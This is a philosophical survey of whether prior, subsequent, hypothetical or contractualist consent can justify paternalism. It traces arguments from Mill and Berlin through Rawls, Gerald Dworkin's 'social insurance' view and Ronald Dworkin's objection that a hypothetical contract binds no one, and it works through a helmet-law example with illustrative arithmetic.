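# Hypothetical, later and contractualist consent as justifications of paternalism

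## Paternalism and consent before 1971

Paternalism is interference with a person's choices for that person's own good. A state practises it when it fines motorcyclists for riding without a helmet, as does a hospital when it gives a transfusion to a patient who has refused one on religious grounds. Immanuel Kant called paternalism the greatest despotism imaginable, and in 1859 John Stuart Mill ruled it out altogether for adults of sound mind. Few philosophers since have gone quite as far as Mill, but many who defend some paternalism have felt that they must justify it to the person interfered with in her own terms, and have tried to do so by appealing to her consent. Since she objects now, this has to be consent that she gave earlier, will give later, or would give if she saw the matter clearly.

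Real helmet laws seldom rest on paternalism alone. The Rhode Island Supreme Court upheld one, reasoning that riders without helmets might become public charges. The American philosopher Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism*, thought this reasoning very dubious. To isolate the question of paternalism, we can consider a rider whose injuries would burden only herself.

### What consent does, and its four kinds

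Consent changes what other people may do. Heidi Hurd, a philosopher of law, described it in *The Moral Magic of Consent* (1996) as a way of creating rights for others by an act of will. Entering someone's house for dinner, for example, is a trespass unless the owner consents. David Enoch, in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (2017), calls this the exercise of a normative power, meaning an ability to change rights and duties by choosing to change them. Consent has this effect even when it is unwise. If I let a careless friend borrow my car, he does not wrong me by driving it away. Likewise, an unwise refusal still withholds permission. Paternalism therefore needs a defence even when it does a great deal of good, because the person who interferes may lack the permission that would ordinarily make the act acceptable.

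Suppose a motorcyclist refuses to wear a helmet, and a friend who has her keys will not hand them over until she puts one on.

*Actual consent* is agreement that she gives in words or conduct. If she says "all right, keep them until I've found my helmet", her friend wrongs nobody by keeping the keys. *Prior consent* is actual consent given before an intervention that she may resist when it comes. Suppose she told him last week never to let her ride without a helmet, whatever she might say at the time, and tonight she is late and wants her keys. The classic example is Odysseus, who ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and to ignore him when the Sirens' song made him beg for release. In these cases the person has consented, but it is hard to know whether the earlier or the later instruction governs.

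*Subsequent consent* comes after the intervention. Suppose she gives in, falls off the bike at a bend, walks away and thanks him. When he kept the keys, he could only predict that she would thank him.

*Hypothetical consent* is agreement that she has not given but would give under stated conditions. The friend might say that she would agree if she had read the injury figures, if she were not in a hurry, or if she weighed ten seconds of inconvenience against a fractured skull as a rational person would. The first condition adds information and leaves the judgment to her, while the last comes close to replacing her judgment with somebody else's. Anyone who appeals to hypothetical consent has to say which conditions count and why.

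### Mill's ban and his two hard cases

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that society may compel an adult only to prevent harm to others. He did not apply this principle to children. Nobody may force an adult to do something because it would make him happier, or because other people think it wise or even right. Others may still advise, instruct and persuade him, and may avoid him if they dislike his conduct. The friend can therefore argue with the rider for as long as she will listen, and can refuse to ride with her, but on Mill's principle he must give back the keys.

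Mill defended his opposition to paternalism in two ways, which Dworkin later distinguished. The first was that even the most ordinary person knows their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can, and cares more about the outcome. Society has to act on general presumptions, which may be false, and officials may apply even true ones to the wrong person. So when the public interferes in purely personal conduct, it will probably do so wrongly. Mill concluded that, on balance, people do better by letting each other live as they please.

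This is a claim about how things usually turn out, and Mill's critics attacked it as one. James Fitzjames Stephen, a judge and fellow utilitarian, replied in *Liberty, Equality, Fraternity* that nobody had proved that most adults know their own interests so well, and pursue them so steadily, that compulsion could never help them. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, a more sympathetic reader, thought that Mill had credited the average person with the psychology of "a middle-aged man whose desires are relatively fixed". Mill himself allowed exceptions in his *Principles of Political Economy*, where he accepted that uneducated people are poor judges of the worth of education, and that people who make irrevocable decisions about their distant future lack the experience that normally makes their judgment worth trusting. With these exceptions, the argument from knowledge supports only a presumption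 against interference, which good enough accident statistics might defeat in the rider's case.

The other defence is Mill's claim that a man's way of laying out his existence is best "because it is his own mode". On this view, choosing is itself valuable, so the rider may lose something when her friend decides for her, even if she is a fool about helmets. This is the argument that could support a flat prohibition, since evidence about skull fractures has no bearing on it. It also explains why consent appeals to anyone who wants to loosen the prohibition. If what matters is that her life should follow her own choices, then an interference that carries out one of those choices seems to escape the objection.

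Mill himself accepted two interferences that raise difficulties for the ban. In the last chapter of *On Liberty* he imagines a man about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe, when there is no time to warn him. An officer, or anybody else, may seize him and turn him back "without any real infringement of his liberty", because liberty consists in doing what one desires, and the man does not desire to fall into the river. Mill similarly argues that the law may require a warning label on poisons, because the buyer cannot wish not to know what is in the bottle.

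Mill concedes that it may be legitimate to forcibly stop a person from doing what he is plainly trying to do, based on an inference about what he wants. But the inference is about something the traveller already wants. He set out to reach the other bank, and the bridge will not take him there. Enoch has since retold the story in terms of the consent the traveller would give if he knew the state of the bridge, while noting that Mill does not put it that way.

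Mill also limited this permission. Where harm is a danger but not a certainty, he held that only the person himself can judge whether his reasons are worth the risk, and others may only warn him. The rider knows roughly what can happen to her and will probably get home unhurt, so Mill would allow others only to warn her. But he exempts from the rule children, the delirious, and anyone in a state of "excitement or absorption" that prevents full reflection. The last exemption could be stretched to cover many people, including a rider who is late for an appointment.

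The other case is a contract by which a man sells himself as a slave. Most civilised countries treat such a contract as void, and Mill approves. The usual reason for leaving a man's voluntary acts alone is respect for his liberty, along with the evidence his choice gives that he finds what he chose desirable or at least bearable. A man who sells himself gives up all later use of that liberty. His remaining a slave is then no evidence that he can bear it, because he is not free to leave. Mill concludes that the principle of freedom cannot require that a man should be free not to be free.

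Mill's argument about slavery concedes more to paternalism than his bridge example does. The traveller is mistaken about a fact, whereas the would-be slave may understand his bargain perfectly and want it. He actually consents, and the law refuses to give his consent effect, for the sake of his own future freedom. A court that refuses to enforce the contract does not force him to leave his chosen master, which softens the point a little, but it still denies him the power to bind himself. Mill saw that the same reasoning applies beyond slavery. He doubted whether, outside contracts for money or money's worth, there is any engagement from which a person should have no liberty at all to withdraw. That doubt bears directly on prior consent. If the rider's instruction last week was an engagement of this sort, Mill gives her a reason to say that she may withdraw it tonight.

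### The real will

Some of Mill's opponents thought his two cases conceded their point. Bernard Bosanquet, a British idealist philosopher, argued in the 1890s that in both cases Mill had appealed from what a man seems to want at the moment to what freedom really requires. Mill had therefore accepted, on a small scale, a theory he rejected in general, that a person has a "real" will which may differ from anything she is aware of wanting. The idea has roots in Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Social Contract*, which says that a citizen who refuses to obey the general will shall be "forced to be free", and it reached the British idealists through Hegel. The historian Quentin Skinner, in *A Third Concept of Liberty* in the London Review of Books, sees the overwhelming influence of T. H. Green in Bosanquet's version.

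Bosanquet argued that what we want at any one moment is partial and often conflicts with what we want at other moments. To state fully what a person wills, we would have to correct today's wish by all her other wishes, then reconcile the result with what other people want, once their wishes had been corrected in the same way. He called the outcome her real will, and admitted that she would not recognize it. He thought the best available guide to it was her society's laws and institutions, which had developed through generations of such correction. On his view, when such a law coerces her, it restrains her passing mood for the sake of her own deeper purpose, so in obeying it she obeys herself.

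The beginning of this argument is plausible enough. The rider wants to set off without fuss, but she also wants to keep her job and see her children grow up. Taken together, her wants may well favour the helmet. A friend who points this out is appealing to her own wants, and he can ask her whether he is right. The later steps remove this check, because once the calculation includes other people's wishes and the law supplies the answer, nothing she says about herself could count as evidence against it.

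Mill's cases support the theory less than Bosanquet supposed. The traveller, told about the bridge, would normally say at once that he had no wish to go into the river, so he can confirm or reject the inference about his will within minutes. The contract of slavery fits better, since nobody expects the man to confirm such an inference. But Mill argues there that respect for liberty gives no support to a contract that ends it, not that the man secretly wills to stay free.

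Bosanquet wanted the state to use compulsion only to remove hindrances, because he held that an action done from fear of punishment loses its value as part of a good life. He still thought force was sometimes justified by what people really willed. After spectators drowned at the launch of the warship *Albion* in June 1898, he remarked that the disaster had happened because the authorities used too little force against the crowd's momentary eagerness and in favour of what one could fairly presume its real will to be. Most people would agree with him about the crowd, but the restraint in his politics came from his view of what force can achieve, not from the idea of a real will.

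### Berlin's warning

Isaiah Berlin made the classic attack on this way of thinking in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, his 1958 inaugural lecture at Oxford. He distinguished "negative" liberty, the area within which other people leave a person alone, from "positive" liberty, which is being one's own master. The idea of self-mastery suggests two selves, a rational one that ought to rule and an impulsive one that ought to submit. Someone else can then claim to speak for the rational self.

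Berlin granted that we may at times justifiably coerce people for their own good, in the name of a goal such as public health that they would pursue if they were more enlightened. He thought this implied "at most" that they would not resist if they were rational and as wise as the person coercing them. He objected to moving from the claim that they would want it to the claim that in their true selves they already do. He called this a "monstrous impersonation", which equates what someone would choose if he were something he is not with what he actually seeks and chooses.

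The difference matters because it determines whether the rider's complaint needs an answer. If the friend says that he is overriding her because he knows better, she has lost some liberty and he has to show that the loss was worth it. If he says that she has really chosen the helmet, he has no loss to justify, and her protest is only a sign that she is being irrational. Berlin found the political form of this argument in Kant's concession that a law I would approve as a rational being takes away none of my rational freedom. On this view, the legislator cannot consult everyone, so he consults his own reason. Those who disagree with the result must to that extent be irrational, and their disagreement becomes a ground for repressing them. A theory that began with each person's capacity to govern herself therefore leads to what Berlin called the rule of experts.

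Berlin grouped hypothetical and subsequent consent together as justifications for coercion. Edmund Burke had defended an individual's "right" to restraint in his own interest by citing the "presumed consent of every rational creature". Johann Gottlieb Fichte had defended compulsory education by telling the pupil that he would later recognise the reasons for it. Berlin put Mill's example of stopping a man from crossing an unsafe bridge next to Fichte's argument, introducing it with the words "Even Mill". The comparison is a little unfair to Mill. His rescuer acts in an emergency and must warn the man as soon as there is time. The rescuer also relies on the man's ordinary wish not to fall, whereas Fichte's educator relies on approval from a person whom the education has yet to produce.

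Berlin's better criticism of Mill concerns the definition of liberty used in the bridge case. If liberty is doing what one desires, a tyrant could free his subjects by training them to desire only what he allows. Berlin therefore rejected the definition, which removes Mill's basis for saying that the rescuer infringes no liberty. On the negative view of liberty, the rescuer does restrict the traveller, though only for a moment and for an excellent reason. Berlin made the general point that "curtailing freedom isn't the same as freedom" in a 1962 television interview, which the Isaiah Berlin Virtual Library reproduces.

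Paternalism takes more from a person than the options it blocks. Berlin thought it despotic because it insults a person's conception of herself as someone who is determined to live by her own purposes, whether or not they are rational or benevolent, and who is entitled to have others recognise her as such. A rider might accept every figure her friend quotes and still resent him for this insult.

These objections do not refute the more modest claim that people would consent if they were better informed or more rational. Berlin accepted that this is sometimes true, and that coercing them is sometimes justified, but he did not explain how far their hypothetical consent helps to justify the coercion. A friend who says only that the rider would accept the helmet if she took in the figures does not impersonate her, but he has not shown that he has her permission either. Can what she would want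 help to justify his action without his pretending that she already wants it?

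## Rawls and Gerald Dworkin on what rational people would accept, 1971–1972

In the early 1970s the American philosophers John Rawls and Gerald Dworkin used hypothetical consent in a more limited way, to which Berlin's objection does not obviously apply. Both admitted that paternalism takes liberty away, and neither claimed that the person restrained secretly wants the restraint. They asked what protection against their own failings rational people would agree to in advance, and used the answer to separate acceptable restraints from unacceptable ones. Dworkin's essay appeared in a collection in 1971 and again in the journal *The Monist* in 1972. Rawls gave the subject about two pages in *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised in 1999) and referred readers to Dworkin in a footnote.

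### Insurance behind the veil

Rawls looked for the principles that should govern a society's basic institutions by imagining people choosing them together in what he called the original position. There, a "veil of ignorance" hides from each person her place in society, her talents and her aims in life. Nobody can tailor a principle to her own advantage, so Rawls took whatever they would all accept to be fair. He argued that they would give priority to equal basic liberties, which a society could then restrict only for the sake of liberty itself. He discusses paternalism in section 39, where he spells out this priority, because paternalism leaves a person with less freedom.

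When the parties choose these principles, they assume that they will be rational and able to manage their own affairs, but afterwards they have reason to consider that this may be false. One of them may be a child, may be unable to decide because of an injury or mental illness, or may be a capable adult with foolish inclinations. Rawls thought it rational for her to insure against these possibilities by authorising others to act for her and, if necessary, to override her wishes at the time. She would also consent to "a scheme of penalties" that gives her a motive to avoid foolish acts, and to measures that undo some of the consequences of her imprudence.

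It is hard to tell whether this policy covers a motorcyclist who will not wear her helmet, and Rawls did not settle the point. The penalties for foolish acts sound very like helmet fines. Yet he also wrote that the authorisation takes effect "only when we cannot look after our own good", and he required an "evident failure or absence of reason and will". A rider who is late and leaves her helmet at home can look after her own good but fails to. If we read Rawls's restriction strictly, others may act for the delirious and the very young but must leave her alone. If we follow the penalties instead, others may fine her, but then almost any imprudence might qualify.

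Anyone who acts under the authorisation must follow the person's own settled preferences and interests, so far as these are not irrational. Suppose a surgeon must choose between two operations for an unconscious singer, and knows that she cares more about her voice than about a few extra months of life. He should choose the operation that spares her voice. If he knows nothing about her, he should rely on what Rawls called primary goods, such as liberty, opportunity and income, which it is rational to want whatever else one wants. The less we know about a person, the more we act for her as we would for ourselves in the original position. Rawls added that we must be able to argue that she will accept our decision once she develops or recovers her reason.

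Because of that last requirement, the bioethicists Charles Culver and Bernard Gert counted Rawls's view among the "thank-you theories" of paternalism in 1982, as Macario Alemany García reports in *El concepto y la justificación del paternalismo* (2005). The label is not quite fair, because Rawls denied that eventual acceptance is enough. He imagined two people of sound mind with opposed religious beliefs, and a psychological process that could convert each to the other's view. Even though both would sincerely hold their new beliefs, nobody may impose the process on them, since neither has suffered any failure of reason and the process disregards what they care about. By the same argument, a friend who could hypnotise the rider into loving helmets would not be justified in doing so.

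How much the veil of ignorance must hide depends on what people are deciding. When the parties choose the rules, they must not know their own values or how prone they are to lapses. Someone who knew that she was steady would reject protection against lapses, and someone who knew that she hated risk might vote to ban mountaineering for everyone. A surgeon deciding how to treat a patient needs to know what that patient values, or he will treat all patients alike. The full veil also hides the parties' historical circumstances, so they cannot know how many lives a helmet law would save. They can choose only general principles about who may intervene, when, and by what standard. Rawls left particular laws to a later, legislative stage, at which people know the general facts about their society but still not their own position in it.

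Because the parties do not know their final ends, they also limit the paternalism they accept as insurance. They want to guarantee those ends "whatever these are", so none of them will agree to let other people remake her convictions, which for all she knows are ones she would die for.

### From Odysseus to a blank cheque

Dworkin began by setting aside laws that only look paternalistic, such as a law limiting the working week to forty hours. The workers may all want the limit, even though each would gain by working longer if the others kept to it. The law then enforces a judgment they already share rather than imposing one on them. A helmet law differs because some riders reject the judgment behind it, and others accept it but ride without helmets anyway.

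Dworkin drew a narrow principle from Mill's refusal to enforce a contract of slavery: paternalism is permissible to preserve a wider range of freedom for the person it restricts. He then asked how far this principle could extend. He took parents' power over their children as one model, limited by "future-oriented consent", meaning what the child will later come to welcome. He agreed with Berlin that we gain nothing by telling adults that coercion carries out their real will, but still thought consent "the only acceptable way of trying to delimit an area of justified paternalism".

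Dworkin started from actual agreement. Odysseus's crew may ignore his pleas, even if he claims to have changed his mind, because he wanted to guard against a change of mind. Voters may tell their representatives to raise taxes to halt inflation, and then resent the smaller pay cheque. In both cases the people restricted had asked for the measure. Riders have not asked for helmet laws, so Dworkin turned to consent to a system of government, in which elected representatives may protect citizens' interests "in certain limited ways". We all know that we are at times irrational, weak or ignorant, and he suggested it would be prudent to take out "social insurance policies" against ourselves. We find out what such a policy covers by asking what fully rational individuals would accept as protection.

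At each step the person's own act contributes less. Odysseus gave an order, while a voter gave a mandate only if she voted for the winning side. Few citizens have ever consented to their system of government in the way Odysseus consented to being restrained, and nobody has signed the insurance policy, so by this stage Dworkin was no longer describing an actual agreement. Whether an unsigned policy can bind anyone soon became a separate dispute. Dworkin saw a different danger more clearly. Because the imagined agreement comes before any specific measure, he compared it to "a more-or-less blank check", and he spent much of the rest of the essay trying to set its limits.

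### What the policy would cover

Dworkin argued that rational people would want to secure goods such as health, because anyone needs health to pursue her own good, whatever she takes that to be. People defend compulsory schooling in the same way. But these goods can conflict with other things a person values. Dworkin gave the example of a Christian Scientist who refuses a blood transfusion because avoiding "impure substances" matters more to him than staying alive. Alemany García objects that even this description understates what is at stake for such a believer, who is weighing his moral integrity and life everlasting against his life. A doctor cannot conclude that this man has made a mistake just because health is useful to everyone. Dworkin therefore had to ask whether a person can give the wrong weight to one of his own values.

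Dworkin applied the idea to two drivers who do not wear seat belts. The first knows the accident statistics and how bad the injuries can be, and insists that the bother of fastening the belt outweighs the risk. Dworkin assumed that this man has ordinary plans and commitments, no wish to hurt himself and no taste for danger. He was inclined to call this judgment irrational, and predicted that we would find inconsistencies in the man's calculations. The second driver was Dworkin himself, who confessed that he made roughly the same calculation as everybody else and then ignored it, perhaps because he knew the risks without feeling them.

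Dworkin found it easier to defend a law that made him wear a seat belt, because it would impose no value on him that he did not already hold. To justify the law for the other driver, who thinks the inconvenience outweighs the risk, he borrowed the philosopher Robert Nozick's case of a man who jumps out of a window believing that he will float upwards. We would hold that man back, by force if necessary, because he does not want to be injured. Dworkin suggested that the driver is in a similar position, since after a bad accident he would admit that the inconvenience had not been so terrible. The comparison is weak because the driver, unlike the jumper, is not wrong about what will happen. His regret in hospital reflects only the outcome in which his gamble failed, and anyone who loses a sensible bet may wish she had never made it. Dworkin partly conceded this when he observed that we are more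 reluctant to consent to interference where the disagreement is about values.

Insurance becomes more attractive when a person cannot undo her decision. An addictive or brain-damaging drug, for example, may end her ability to make reasoned choices. The decision must also be dangerous and have far-reaching effects on her life. Someone who learns chess may permanently lose some of her free time, but nobody would insure against that. Dworkin doubted that even heroin would clearly qualify if addicts had a cheap and adequate supply, so this ground for paternalism may cover less than it seems to.

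Suicide is irreversible too, and people usually decide on it when they are not thinking calmly. Dworkin saw no reason for rational people to accept an absolute prohibition. He thought they would accept an enforced waiting period, like the one the law imposed on couples filing for divorce, because it would protect them from passing despair while leaving them free to act on a settled decision. He imagined a Suicide Board, with a psychologist and a member chosen by the applicant, which would have to meet the applicant but could not refuse her. If nobody could devise a workable arrangement, he was prepared to conclude that there should be no restriction.

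People also misjudge dangers, and Dworkin distinguished three smokers who might do so. The first does not know the facts, such as Dworkin's figure that smoking one to two packs a day shortens life expectancy by 6.2 years. She needs education and warnings. The second knows the facts and wants to stop, but lacks the willpower. Coercion would help her reach her own goal, although any general law would also restrict smokers who do not want to stop. The third and hardest case is the smoker who knows the figures but carries on because she can smoke now and the illness is decades away. Anyone who wants to coerce her must show that she would quit if she weighed the consequences accurately. A rider who knows the injury figures but cannot picture the crash is in much the same position.

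This reasoning could also justify banning mountaineering, bullfighting and motor racing. Dworkin answered that people are entitled to take some risks with their lives, even very great ones. He considered how much of an activity a restriction takes away and how important that activity is to the person. Requiring seat belts leaves driving as it was, whereas banning climbing takes away the whole activity and perhaps a climber's sense of who she is.

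Rational people would also know something about the ignorance, ill will and stupidity of lawmakers; Dworkin cited American drug legislation as evidence. They would therefore attach two conditions to the policy. First, the authorities must raise the matter themselves and prove, to a high standard, what the harm is and how probable it is, so no citizen has to show that her private conduct is safe. Adapting the criminal lawyers' maxim, Dworkin wrote that it is better for two men to ruin themselves than for one man to lose his liberty unjustly. Second, the state must adopt any alternative that achieves the same end without restricting liberty, even at great expense. If riding courses prevented as many injuries as helmets do, the state would have to pay for the courses. Placing the burden of proof on the authorities assumes that interference is wrong unless someone justifies it. Michael Green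 (2010) remarked in *Dworkin on paternalism*, notes for a philosophy class, that Dworkin did little to argue for this assumption, which he largely inherited from Mill.

### The insurance sum

Dworkin gave no formula, but some simple arithmetic shows what a policyholder would have to weigh. Let *p* be the chance that she will lapse, *L* the loss she can expect if she does, *s* the share of that loss which the restriction prevents, and *C* the expected cost to her of living under the restriction. She should accept it if

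*p* × *s* × *L* > *C*

Besides being a nuisance, the law exposes her to penalties and officials' mistakes, and it applies even when she has a good reason to do what it forbids.

A helmet law can illustrate the calculation, with invented figures measured in days of healthy life. Over ten years, a rider has a one-in-five chance of getting into the habit of riding without a helmet. If she does, she runs a one-in-fifty risk of a head injury that would take 10,000 healthy days from her, which makes *L* 200 days. The law prevents 40 per cent of this loss, since some riders ignore it and helmets do not stop every injury. Her expected gain is 0.2 × 0.4 × 200, or 16 days. Spending ten seconds on a strap five hundred times a year for ten years takes about fourteen hours. Even if discomfort and an occasional fine raise the burden to the equivalent of two days, she should accept the policy.

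Now suppose the law bans high mountaineering. She again has a one-in-five chance of a lapse, such as climbing out of vanity or because she cannot imagine falling. A lapse brings a one-in-twenty risk of a death that would shorten her life by 15,000 days, so *L* is 750 days, and the ban prevents 80 per cent of that loss. Her expected gain is 120 days, far more than under the helmet law. If she finds mountains mildly pleasant and would give up 20 days of life to keep them, she should accept the ban. But a mountaineer who has arranged her work and friendships around climbing might give up 1,000 days to keep it, so she should refuse the ban even though she faces the same dangers.

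Behind the veil she does not know which of these people she is. If she averages the costs across them, she will accept the ban whenever fewer than about one in ten of the people it affects are devoted mountaineers. (With a share *m* of them, the expected cost is 1,000*m* + 20(1 − *m*), which reaches 120 when *m* is roughly 0.10.) A minority would then lose the activity central to their lives so that everyone could be spared an occasional folly. Rawls's parties would not reason like this, because they want to secure their final ends whatever those turn out to be. Dworkin's claim that people are entitled to take some great risks also rules out this result, but he did not derive that entitlement from an insurance calculation.

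Dworkin's demand for the least restrictive alternative is also stricter than the sum. The sum would let the state restrict liberty a little more to save a lot of money, and Dworkin forbade this. Douglas Husak, in *Paternalism and Consent*, adds that a law helps people unequally. Seat belts make drowning more likely for a driver whose car plunges into water, and air bags are more dangerous to very short drivers. For these drivers, *s* may be negative. Husak also observes that criminal law protects people by punishing them. Severe penalties may harm a person more than the risk would have, while mild ones may not change her behavior.

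### Values in disguise

Dworkin worried that an argument over what rational people would accept might be "a disguised version of evaluative and normative disagreement". Value judgments can enter the insurance calculation at several points. For example, someone who thinks climbing is foolish in itself will count every ascent as a lapse, while a climber will count only the careless ones, so they may disagree about *p* even if they agree about every recorded death.

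Dworkin's search for inconsistencies is a partial answer, as we can see from the driver who finds seat belts too much bother. If he drives back across town to check that he has locked his front door, and pays extra for better brakes, his own conduct shows that he values safety more than avoiding a little trouble. A critic can point this out without bringing in any outside value. But if he leaves his door unlocked, never sees a doctor and cannot bear straps of any kind, the search finds no inconsistency. It may find none in the Christian Scientist either. Anyone who still calls the driver irrational is saying that he ought to care more about avoiding injury.

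Dworkin avoided most of this trouble by assuming that his driver is "like us in all the relevant respects". Many riders are, and want everything a helmet protects. But the argument gives us little to say to a person with unusual values, who is also the person most likely to object.

### The critics and Dworkin's second thoughts

In *Mill versus Paternalism* (1980), Richard Arneson took Dworkin to conclude, roughly, that we may restrict people's liberty to improve their ability to lead a rationally ordered life. Arneson replied that a restriction may widen a person's later choices but still takes a decision away from her. He also denied that only calm and deliberate acts are authentically a person's own, since an impulsive act may express her settled character. On this view, the parties who insure against impulse have already favored one way of living over others.

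Husak had first attacked the argument in a 1981 article, which Alemany García summarises, by comparing it with a legal device. When a doctor treats an unconscious patient who then refuses to pay, the law lets the doctor recover a reasonable fee as though the patient had agreed, even if the patient wakes up and explains that his religion would have made him refuse treatment. Husak concluded that the patient's will has little to do with the doctor's right to the fee. He argued that the only sensible test of whether someone would consent to an interference is whether it is reasonable, so we might as well ask that directly. In his later essay he listed factors that help to make an interference reasonable: the intrusion is minor, the aim is valuable, the means are likely to work, the person is badly placed to decide for herself, and the intervener stands in the right relation to her. The list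 does not include her agreement, and all but the last factor are close to the terms of the insurance sum.

Alemany García rightly answers that this does not make autonomy irrelevant, because a theory of what is reasonable may itself give autonomy great weight. But then the justification comes from the weight we give autonomy, and the imagined agreement is a way of working out that weight.

Another complaint concerned the argument's scope. Robert Young's *Autonomy and Paternalism* (1982) distinguished "weak" from "strong" paternalism. Weak paternalism responds to a defect in someone's capacity to decide and appeals to the consent she would give if she recovered that capacity. Strong paternalism overrides an informed and voluntary choice. Dworkin's jumper is a case for weak paternalism, but his driver who knows all the statistics looks like a case for strong paternalism, which Dworkin had not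 said whether he meant to defend. Donald VanDeVeer objected that the argument would permit restrictions on competent adults who were merely imprudent, and so gave too little weight to the value of choosing for oneself.

Dworkin addressed this complaint in "Paternalism: Some Second Thoughts" (1983). As Alemany García recounts, he admitted that he had never made clear whether his argument presupposed some deficiency in the person. He had written both about people's irrational tendencies, which raise doubts about their competence, and about dangerous and irreversible decisions, which a competent person can make.

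Dworkin also changed his definition of paternalism, which he had restricted to interference with liberty because he was interested in the limits of state coercion. But a doctor who lies to her dying patients coerces nobody, and neither does a professor who will not recommend a student to a university where he would be "out of his league". Dworkin now held that a paternalist usurps another person's decision. He contrasted this with a daughter who refuses to study law, against her father's wishes, because she believes she would become a better lawyer than he is and that this would hurt him. She acts for his good and against his will, but she is not being paternalistic, because the decision is hers to make.

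Helmet and seat belt laws still seemed right to Dworkin, but he could find no convincing reason to presume that people who ignore such precautions act involuntarily. Nor did he think the burden on others settled the matter. If injured riders leave the public with their bills, the state could make them buy insurance, and helmets may even raise the bills by saving people who then need long treatment. He saw more promise in the distress the rest of us would feel at abandoning the uninsured, but doubted that this was enough. In the end he held that we may require sailors to carry life jackets because doing so reduces their risk and interferes only trivially with their liberty. Here he weighed the benefit against the interference without mentioning what the sailors would agree to. Alemany García thinks triviality cannot suffice without some incompetence, and is willing to presume that helmetless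 riders are incompetent in this one respect. That stretches the word "incompetent" to cover people who may be managing the rest of their lives well.

Dworkin conceded more on slavery. In 1971 he had agreed with Mill that the law may void a slavery contract to protect the man's future freedom. By 1983 he understood autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on the kind of person one wants to be and to take responsibility for it. A man might use that capacity to decide to live at another's command. If that is coherent, we cannot appeal to his autonomy to refuse him. Dworkin thought we might still refuse because few people would want to live in a society that hunts down runaway slaves, or because the man has probably misjudged how best to get what he wants. But the narrow principle from which the insurance argument had grown no longer fitted slavery, the case that had suggested it.

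Thaddeus Mason Pope (2005), in *Monstrous Impersonation*, a law review article that takes its title from Berlin, recommended abandoning consent as a defence of paternalism towards people who choose voluntarily. He argued that most such defences are incoherent or carry no moral weight, and that the few that survive depend on the benefit to the person. He concluded that lawmakers should openly weigh that benefit against the loss of liberty. That would be a more honest way to defend a helmet law. It helps less with the mountaineer, because a legislator must still decide whose values determine how much her liberty counts. Rawls answered that question by using her own values wherever we know them.

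## The objection that a hypothetical contract binds no one, 1973–2009

In *The Original Position* (1973), the American philosopher Ronald Dworkin asked why an agreement that nobody has made should count for anything. He was writing about the hypothetical agreement behind Rawls's principles of justice, not about paternalism. But his objection also applies to Gerald Dworkin's defence of helmet laws, which relied on the same kind of agreement.

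### No contract at all

When two people sign a contract, their signatures give us a reason to enforce it, whatever their reasons for signing. We may fairly hold one of them to it even if she misjudged her interests. Ronald Dworkin argued that a hypothetical contract gives us no such reason, because it is "no contract at all" rather than a weaker kind. If you had proposed a rule before a game, I might have accepted it. My reasons for accepting it may also be reasons to apply it to me now, but the fact that I would have agreed is not an additional reason.

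Suppose the owner of a painting does not know its value on Monday and would sell it for $100. On Tuesday she discovers it is valuable. It would be unfair for a court to force her on Wednesday to sell it for $100 on the ground that she would have accepted that price on Monday. She may be lucky that nobody asked her then, but her luck does not justify coercing her now. Ronald Dworkin made the same point about betting. Before a race, it may be in my interest to sell my ticket on a longshot for twice what I paid, but that does not entitle you to take it at that price when the longshot is about to win.

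The rider can make this complaint about the insurance policy. On the invented figures for the helmet law, a lapse exposed her to a one-in-fifty risk of a head injury, and the law gave her an expected 16 days of healthy life in return for a burden equal to two. If she now learns that she rides only on quiet lanes, where her risk is one in a thousand, her expected gain falls to a twentieth of that, or 0.8 of a day, which is less than the burden. She would have taken out the policy before she knew this, but she would refuse it now. The insurer could hold her to the policy if she had signed it, but she never did.

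A defender of Rawls can reply that the veil of ignorance hides only knowledge that people could use to bargain unfairly. Ronald Dworkin answered that the veil also changes what it is rational for people to want, by making them more cautious than many of them would be if they knew themselves. If the less cautious principles are plainly unfair, we can reject them for that reason without the veil. If they are not, we have no right to hide the knowledge that would lead people to choose them. The defence of the veil is weaker for paternalism than for the distribution of income, because a rider whose injuries would burden only herself takes nothing from anybody by using what she knows about her own riding. A legislature may be unable to write a separate law for each rider, but that does not mean she has consented to a general one.

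Ronald Dworkin allowed that hypothetical consent sometimes matters. A doctor who finds a man unconscious and bleeding should ask whether he would accept a transfusion if he were awake. If he would, this helps to justify the transfusion, even if the man later undergoes a religious conversion and condemns it. He was inclined to accept the treatment at the time and in the circumstances in which the doctor acted, so he lost nothing by not being asked. The rider's case is different because her friend can ask her, and she has said no.

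Enoch points out that a power to consent, like other powers, has its normal effect only when somebody exercises it. Water that would have been here under other conditions does not relieve my thirst, and a runner who would have won under other conditions does not get the medal. Jeremy Waldron (1987), in *Theoretical Foundations of Liberalism*, argues that we want such a power because we need to control what happens to us but also benefit from other people's help and company, and giving or withholding consent lets us have those benefits without losing control. If other people could obtain the same permission by correctly working out what we would say, we would keep the benefits but lose the control.

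### Agreement as evidence

The objection leaves hypothetical agreement a modest use. In Ronald Dworkin's example, you and I discover halfway through a hand of poker that a card is missing from the deck. You want to abandon the hand, but I refuse because I am sure to win it. You say that I would certainly have agreed to abandon it if we had discussed the possibility before we started. Dworkin took you to mean that your solution is so obviously fair that only someone with an immediate interest in refusing could disagree. You could have argued for its fairness directly, and others later developed this point into a separate objection that hypothetical consent is redundant. But hypothetical consent may still be useful evidence. Enoch compares it to asking what Jesus would do, which can guide a person who does not think that an act is right because Jesus would do it.

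The value of hypothetical agreement as evidence depends on why the person would have agreed. Ronald Dworkin imagined a game in which I would have accepted your rule only because I badly wanted to play and you insisted on it. In that case my hypothetical agreement is no evidence of whether the rule is fair, and I can reply that I am glad you did not bring it up. Similarly, most motorcyclists would accept a helmet rule if they could not get a licence otherwise, which shows how much they want to ride.

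Suppose, however, that nearly all riders who have read the injury figures and are not in a hurry favour the helmet law. This would be decent evidence that helmets are sensible for most people. The rider who is running late also resembles the poker player, since she has an immediate motive for refusing what she might have accepted yesterday. But the poker player wants to keep money that other people have a claim to, while the rider is risking her own head. She can accept all the evidence and still object that her friend has shown only that she is being unwise, which riders are normally allowed to be.

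### Will and reasons

Waldron distinguished theories of consent that appeal to people's wills from theories that appeal to their reasons. Rousseau's theory appeals to the will, since he insisted that the people must regularly express their will in person and would not let representatives make laws for them. Kant's theory appeals to reasons, since he held that a law is just if a whole people could possibly agree to it, even if they would probably refuse if asked today. Waldron observed that once we ask what people would accept, our main concern shifts from their wills to the reasons they might have for choosing one way or another.

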